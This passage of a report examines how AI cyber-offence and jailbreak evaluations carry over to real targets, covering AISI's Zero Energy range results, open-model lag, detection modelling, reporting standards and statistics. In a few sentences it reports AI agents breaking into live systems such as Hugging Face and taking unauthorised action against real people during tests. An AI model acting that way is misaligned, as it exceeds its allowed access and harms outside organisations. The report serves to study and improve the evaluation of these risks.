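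Short tasks would have been an even worse guide. AISI's suite of narrow tasks includes six that it estimates would take a human expert 8 to 12 hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Yet on The Last Ones, a range that takes a human perhaps twice as long, GPT-5.5 failed seven times in ten with up to 100 million tokens. The range's greater length may explain part of the gap, but the narrow tasks are also self-contained and don't require an agent to move between machines.

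Results from another team's industrial range were quite different from those on Cooling Tower. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that models tested by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated industrial lab met every objective in eight scenarios. From a foothold at the network's edge, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The two tests used different networks and took place months apart, so comparing them can't show which is closer to a real plant.

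### Zero Energy

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

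Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for agents to find, so a model could not have memorised the intended solution and could succeed only by finding weaknesses that the designers had left by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
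|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Both Astra models have the same success rates, but the newer one took about a third of the time. Reporting only the share of runs solved would miss that improvement. The jump from solving no runs to solving all of them also doesn't show how far Sol was from succeeding.

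GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate in further runs on the same network. All 23 successful runs attacked that one network. If it happened to contain a weakness that suited the Astra models, they would succeed there every time but might not do so elsewhere. To estimate their success rate on hardened networks in general, AISI would need to test them on several, preferably from different designers.

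The test conditions also limit what the results show about real attacks. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. The simulation had no security staff to notice an intrusion and no AI system to respond to one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well inside the simulation.

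The models also started with more access than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the runs don't show whether the models could have completed the whole attack. The mistake matters less for comparisons with the older ranges, which also start after the attacker has gained access to the network.

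Some differences could make a real company easier to attack than Zero Energy. The range has no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. It also lacks the cloud services that most organisations now depend on, and those could make an attack easier or harder.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI says its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It can also qualify by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is direct evidence of the second ability, but one simulated network can't show what a model would do to many real ones. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets,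 so "hardened" doesn't mean the same level of protection in every test.

AISI has so far tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy. Mythos Preview solved both older ranges, but no published result shows whether it could solve this one.

### How far behind are open models?

The apparent gap between two models also depends on whether they are tested on short tasks or ranges. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two open-weight models and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

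| Open model | On 70 short tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, which seems too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones. The model did worse than one released seven months earlier, and that older model was not among the strongest of its time at hacking.

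GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones range and then stalled. Testing only the first third of the range would have shown no gap between them. AISI can't tell whether GLM stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Only the second explanation would imply that short tasks systematically overstate the ability of models like GLM.

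The different token limits don't seem to be the main reason the gaps differ. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per short task and 100 million per range run, but when it repeated the test on a larger set of short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

The comparison would change again if the budget were set in money. A full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help only if they varied enough for a few to get much further than the average.

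### Trials on real code

Most evidence from real organisations concerns finding flaws rather than breaking in. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public code. They found 407 weaknesses, including some that could have let an attacker bypass a login or run code on a government service. The teams fixed all the critical ones and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

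The models cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting the cost of the staff who checked the results. The trial shows that models can find serious flaws in code that nobody wrote as a test. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. It also had no comparison group. Some teams ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the models the output. Some of the findings were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had contained.

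The UK Government warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws. It also reports that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code when set up carefully. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the choice of model made the difference between always failing and always succeeding. Range rankings may therefore be a poor guide to which model is most useful for checking code.

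Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the same question for Mythos Preview in June, considering two skills separately. For developing exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos or on benchmarks where both models already scored near the maximum.

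The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos became available to selected companies. But Anthropic had also offered those companies up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Separating the two explanations would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

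The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got much less out of Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were good at finding flaws, since the maintainers had reportedly used several of them on the code. But those tools had also removed the easier flaws before Mythos examined the code. The result therefore applies to heavily checked software and is weak evidence of how Mythos would do on a company's own code that nobody has examined closely.

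### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

The share of known flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, though one might expect it to grow if AI were making attacks easier. The number of newly recorded flaws has more than doubled. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

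At a steady share of 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would still rise, from about 670 of those from 2025 to 1,400 of those from 2026. If AI had only added tens of thousands of flaws that no attacker cares about, the share should have fallen by about half. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two counts and attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a share of about 1% for flaws found with AI, which is lower than for flaws in general but not close to zero.

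The number of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many attacks took place, since criminals may use one flaw against a single company or thousands. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, as of early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had already concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

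By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using freely available hacking software, often with cheap open models, against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. Such attacks can succeed without the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The Last Ones, which has weak defences and planted flaws, may be the more relevant test for these organisations.

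*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached live systems by accident during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which shows that capability seen in tests can reach a production system.

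One such case shows that a break-in is possible, but estimating how often attempts succeed also requires knowing how many were made. One success in ten attempts would imply a very different risk for the next organisation than one in ten thousand. Outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed, and they learn of successes only if somebody notices and reports them.

Even when the number of runs is known, a rate measured in one test may not apply elsewhere. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of one challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. That 8% isn't the chance that an agent would break into a given organisation, or even the chance that agents would misbehave in another test.

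### Why a range can mislead in both directions

Ranges overstate capability most obviously by leaving out defenders. How much this matters depends on how often defenders notice an attack. Take an agent that solves a 32-step range 30% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones. Suppose that defenders have the same independent chance at each step of noticing the agent and shutting it out.

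| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of avoiding detection throughout | Success with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 1% | 72% | 22% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

None of the detection rates comes from a real network, and evaluators can't work out real-network rates from runs without defenders. The agents in AISI's ranges had no reason to avoid setting off alerts, so they may have set off more than they would in a real attack. Defenders may also notice an intrusion but respond too late. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack at that speed could finish before a company without night staff saw the first alert.

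A low success rate against one company can still mean a high risk across many. At 6% per target, an attacker who tried 20 similar companies would have about a 70% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes were independent.

Limits on tokens, tools and tuning have the opposite effect, making models look less capable than they are. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI ran its narrow tasks with simple agent software and a deliberately low token limit to keep results comparable over time, and says that both choices lead it to understate what models can do. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. On Zero Energy, the agents worked without human help, and might have got further or finished sooner with a skilled person steering them.

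We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and their net effect depends on the target. At a small firm that nobody monitors, the range's lack of defenders hardly matters, so a range with tight limits could understate the danger. At a bank with round-the-clock security staff, the same score could be far too high. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would let it measure the detection rates assumed in the table above.

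## How evaluators should report transfer

Readers can allow for a test's lack of defenders or tight token limit only if the evaluator reports them. Several groups have published guidance on reporting AI evaluations, mostly for single benchmarks. They give more advice on describing a test than on showing that its result holds elsewhere.

### What existing standards ask for

The most detailed guidance comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), whose *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and expect the criteria to extend fairly easily to cybersecurity. For each test, a developer must describe the attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI capability that would make it possible. For full credit, the developer must also mention any major limits on the test's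 relevance, such as differences between the measured ability and the real one.

This is a partial description of the target population. A developer can earn full credit by admitting that a result might not carry over beyond the test set, without checking whether it does. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately assess only the reporting, so even a badly designed test can meet every criterion.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions. The models are long out of date, and developers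 may report more now.

One case from the audit shows how much a test's answer format can matter. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio, the test's developer, later required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the easier version would have thought the newer model was no better.

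In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, released a draft guide, AI 800-2, and it asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft encourages evaluators to define what they are measuring, design tests that reflect real-world use, and avoid claims beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require a description of the target population or any further evidence. An evaluator could also follow the advice about scope just by claiming less. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's suggestion that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and asks for the variation between runs to be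 published too.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* in July 2026. The guidance asks evaluators to justify a benchmark's relevance to real-world uses and, as far as is practical, to test models under the conditions in which people will use them. If a benchmark relates only indirectly to the ability of interest, evaluators should support the link with evidence from use cases, threat models and expert knowledge. This comes close to requiring evidence beyond the test set, but evaluators could satisfy it with expert judgement alone. The guidance also excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover most of the jailbreak and cyber evaluations in which transfer matters.

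A footnote in the same document cites a stricter rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. Testing an attack on a second population would be one way to do so.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting framework that covers a test's goals, validity, held-out data and contamination, but evaluators don't have to fill in every field. A card can therefore omit both the target population and any evidence beyond the test set.

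Reuel and colleagues also surveyed public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation was complete. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A small gap between a source score from one publication and a target score from another is therefore weak evidence of a transfer loss.

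### A minimum report

An evaluator could follow all this guidance and still leave readers unable to calculate a transfer loss. The table lists eight items that would let readers calculate the loss and judge the result. "Inferred" marks recommendations based on the experiments with passwords, jailbreaks and hacking rather than on published guidance.

| What to report | Where the recommendation comes from |
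|---|---|
| Source and target populations | McCaslin and colleagues ask for the attacker and type of misuse; the rest is inferred |
| Reasons for choosing the targets | McCaslin and colleagues ask this about test questions; extending it to targets is inferred |
| The full transfer matrix, including failures | Inferred, though the NIST draft suggests item-level results |
| Source drop, target shortfall and absolute success | Inferred, partly from Calderon and colleagues' work on language tasks |
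| Attack budget | McCaslin and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Any adaptation to the target | Chouldechova and colleagues separate direct from transferred attacks; counting queries is inferred |
| Overlap and date checks | The International Network covers contamination; comparing dates is inferred |
| The population to which the claim extends | The NIST draft, as Smith reports |

Descriptions of the source and target let a reader judge whether the two differ in ways that affect the attack. For passwords, the relevant details include the site's language, its password rules and the date of the leak. For models, they include the version, safeguards and any shared ancestry; for networks, patching, monitoring and the attacker's starting access.

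Evaluators should also describe what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activity that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break AI companies' usage policies. They judged that only one of the ten prompts would clearly break OpenAI's policies if a model answered it. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that an attack works on requests that really are harmful.

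Evaluators rarely draw targets at random. They may choose models that are cheap to run, networks they already have, or systems on which a similar attack has worked before. Any of these choices can raise or lower the success rate, and a reader who knows the reason for the choice can at least guess which. Recording the choice before running any attack makes it harder to drop inconvenient targets later. The International Network regards such advance commitment, called preregistration, as best practice for AI evaluations in general.

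Evaluators should report the full matrix because failures are easy to leave out. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time on average across five targets, omitting one on which it never worked raises the average to 50%. Evaluators should leave untested pairs blank so that nobody mistakes them for failures. They should also check zeros, since a broken test environment and a resistant target produce the same score.

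Scoring errors can create an apparent transfer loss where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. If the first model were the source and the second the target, the source drop would be 23% instead of zero. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target.

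Evaluators should report source drop and target shortfall alongside the success rates. A source drop of 50% could mean a fall from 90% to 45% or from 2% to 1%, and a defender would respond very differently to the two. Measuring target shortfall requires developing the same attack on the target, which may be too expensive or impossible. In that case, the evaluator should leave the figure out and explain why, so that readers don't mistake the source drop for a measure of what the attacker lost by not developing the attack on the target.

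A report should state the attack budget, such as the number of responses sampled per request, because the success rate depends on it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The researchers drew 392 responses to each harmful request for the higher-scoring method and kept the most promising one, but drew only one for the other method, so the two rates don't show which method works better. The report should also say how much effort went into developing the attack on the source, because a longer search might find an attack that transfers better.

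Adapting an attack to the target moves transfer success closer to home success, so the evaluator should report how often the attacker queried the target, what it could see of the responses, and whether anyone adjusted the prompts or software after early failures. The International Network recommends making such adjustments on one part of a benchmark and reporting results on another. This guards against an inflated score, but both parts come from the same population, so the result still measures home success.

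Overlap between source and target can hide a loss in transfer, and simple checks can miss the overlap. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) first divided a set of maths problems into a small group for making predictions and a larger one for checking them. No template was in both groups, but most of the original questions behind the small group's templates also had templates in the larger group, because each question had templates at several difficulty levels. Correcting this barely changed the main result, but Qiu had to redo the analysis to find that out.

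Dates matter because a model may have trained on any target that was public before its knowledge cutoff. This problem led OpenAI to build its newer ExploitBench set. Private test data reduces the risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on private data, starting with models that process both images and text.

Evaluators also need to state how far their claim extends. In its *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. Estimates for all similar questions have wider margins of error, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in general. Similarly, an evaluator's claim might cover the tested targets, similar targets, or a different kind of target. To extend a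 claim from simulated networks to real companies, the evaluator needs to argue that the two share the conditions the attack depends on, because no margin of error covers that step.

### Why targets are the unit of replication

Suppose an evaluator develops an attack on one model and then tries it 40 times on each of five others, with these invented results.

| Target | Successes in 40 attempts | Success rate |
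|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 90% |
| B | 32 | 80% |
| C | 8 | 20% |
| D | 4 | 10% |
| E | 0 | 0% |

Altogether, 80 of the 200 attempts succeed, or 40%. If the evaluator pools the attempts and assumes that they are independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 points, so the attack appears to succeed between 33% and 47% of the time. None of the five targets has a success rate in that range.

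The margin is too narrow because the calculation treats the 36 successes on target A as 36 separate pieces of evidence about models in general. They are really evidence about A. Another 40 attempts on A would confirm that it is vulnerable and reveal almost nothing about a sixth model. For a claim about models in general, the sample consists of five models, and the calculation should start from their five success rates:

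standard deviation of the five rates = 41.8 points

standard error = 41.8 / √5 = 18.7 points

95% margin = 2.78 × 18.7 = 52 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

More attempts on the same five targets would barely narrow the margin. Even 4,000 attempts on each would narrow it by less than half a point if the success rates stayed about the same. Spreading the original 200 attempts over 20 targets, with ten attempts on each, would cut the margin to about 20 points if the new targets varied as much as these five.

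*Pseudoreplication* means treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares a model that answers many prompts to a person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment. The experimenter gets 40 observations, but they all come from one person.

Qiu measured how much shared templates can affect the precision of AI benchmark scores. When a test contained 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws of problems. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the shared templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

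Statisticians describe the loss of precision with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per target, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes on the same target are. If the choice of target makes no difference, ρ is 0 and every attempt counts as an independent observation. ρ is 1 when all attempts on a target have the same outcome, so repeating them adds no information. In the invented example ρ is about 0.63, which gives a design effect of about 25. The 200 attempts provide only about as much information as eight attempts, each on a different target.

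Qiu found a smaller effect among software tasks grouped by code repository, where the median ρ was 0.034. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Attempts are the right unit when the claim concerns a single target, such as whether an agent can reliably break into one particular range. If the evaluator wants only the average for these five models, the margin is about 4 points, because it doesn't have to allow for untested models. The pooled margin of 7 points is too wide for these five models and far too narrow for models in general.

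The 52-point margin assumes that the evaluator drew the five targets independently and at random from the population of interest, and that success rates in that population roughly follow a bell curve. The second assumption is doubtful because the rates here bunch towards the two ends of the scale. The resulting interval runs from −12% to 92%, although a success rate can't be negative. Cutting the interval off at zero would remove the impossible values, but the margin would still depend on the doubtful assumption.

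An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for the median without assuming that success rates are normally distributed. Each randomly chosen target has an even chance of falling above or below the population's median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The evaluator can therefore be about 94% confident that the median success rate is between the lowest and highest observed rates, 0% and 90%. This range is barely informative, but five targets that differ so much can't support a more precise claim. If three of the five were versions of the same model, the evaluator's confidence in even this range should be lower than 94%.

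More elaborate methods are also unreliable with so few targets. One common method estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole groups from the data. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% of the time with two code repositories. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections, which is far more models than most transfer studies include.

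Earlier evaluations can supply some of the missing information. In the maths test, Qiu estimated ρ from separate data and widened the ordinary intervals to match. For scores based on the average attempt, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. When the model needed only one success in 16 tries, they contained it 76% of the time with ten templates, so the correction may not work for jailbreak tests that allow many attempts. With only a handful of targets, an evaluator should report every target's success rate, whichever interval accompanies the average.

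### Average or worst case

A safety decision often depends on whether a result crosses a threshold, and the average and the worst case can fall on opposite sides of it. In the invented example, with a threshold of 50%, the result would be safe on average (40%) but not in the worst case (90%).

If attacks reach targets more or less at random, the average is the better guide to total harm because, when weighted by how common each kind of target is, it predicts how many the attack will compromise. The worst result also depends on how many targets the evaluator tests. If one target in ten has a serious weakness, an evaluator who tests five targets has a 41% chance of including at least one weak target, while one who tests 20 has an 88% chance. A rule based on the worst result would therefore penalise thorough testing, and one misconfigured target could decide the outcome.

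Attackers, however, can often choose their targets. Someone with access to all five models will use the one on which the attack works 90% of the time, and the other models' resistance won't prevent the harm. Averages can also hide how serious the failures are. The Princeton researchers note that rare but disastrous failures can be worse than frequent harmless ones. The International Network suggests using average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. The NIST draft similarly allows evaluators to focus on "best- or worst-case behavior" when the stakes are high.

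The wording of the threshold settles some of this disagreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds that members of this industry group had adopted by January 2026. One of Meta's is the automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment that follows best security practice. A confirmed success on one suitable network would be strong evidence that a model had reached this threshold, however often it failed elsewhere. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is by developing working attacks on many hardened systems, so the evaluator needs to know how many different targets it can beat. Neither the average nor the highest success rate shows that number.

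The Forum says that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It also finds little agreement on best security practice. Two evaluators could therefore test a model on "hardened" networks with very different defences and reach opposite conclusions. This is another reason to describe the targets in detail.

Showing that a model falls short of a threshold is much harder than showing that it has reached one. If an attack fails on all five randomly chosen targets, as many as 45% of targets in the population could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Reducing that figure to below 5% would require the attack to fail on all of 59 targets. Both figures assume that the evaluator always recognises a vulnerable target. On target E, all 40 attempts failed, but the Wilson interval for the success rate still extends to almost 9%.

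McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. An evaluator testing transfer should likewise decide in advance whether the average, the highest rate or the number of vulnerable targets will determine the outcome. The report should still give all three, along with the number of targets tested, because readers may face different risks. Applying the request to transfer is an inference, but an evaluator who doesn't decide in advance could choose whichever summary looked best afterwards.

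### How much to disclose

Full disclosure would let other researchers rerun an attack and find errors in the scoring. McCaslin and colleagues also argue that openness makes it harder for companies to mislead the public about safety. They cite the drug company Merck, which for years obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to release transcripts, which can reveal failures that a final score doesn't show. In a customer-service test, transcripts showed that the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Transcripts of transferred attacks could show whether an attack succeeded in the intended way or through a flaw in the test.

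The main objection to publishing attacks is that a tested attack is ready to use. One that works on many systems is especially valuable to criminals, so the results most worth checking are often the most dangerous to publish. A transfer matrix can help attackers even without the attacks themselves, because it shows which targets are weakest. Publication can also spoil the test for later models, since developers may train them to resist the published attacks.

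McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used a similar system when they released only some of their attacks publicly. A partly redacted example can also help. Reed and colleagues argue that even one question from a private test gives outsiders a useful idea of what the test measures.

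Tiered release suits transfer results because none of the eight items in the minimum report requires the text of an attack. An evaluator could publish the populations, budgets, checks and full matrix, and share the attacks and transcripts only with organizations that can verify them. Readers could then calculate both losses and their margins of error. If naming a vulnerable target would put it at immediate risk, the public version could identify it only by type until its developer has fixed the weakness. This division between public and restricted material is an inference, and no study has tested whether it helps attackers less than full disclosure does.

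Sharing restricted material only with a reviewing body also has drawbacks. Independent researchers can't check the material themselves and have to trust a body that may lack the time, skill or independence to review it properly. The body should state exactly what it checked, because confirming that it received the data is much weaker evidence than reporting that it reran the attacks and got similar results. Evaluators might also label embarrassing results as sensitive. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for every target, even if the targets are identified only by a general label, would limit this.

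The case for withholding attacks also depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A company can update a model it runs on its own servers, and publishing the attack does less harm once it has. But a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an attack may stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses that version of the model.
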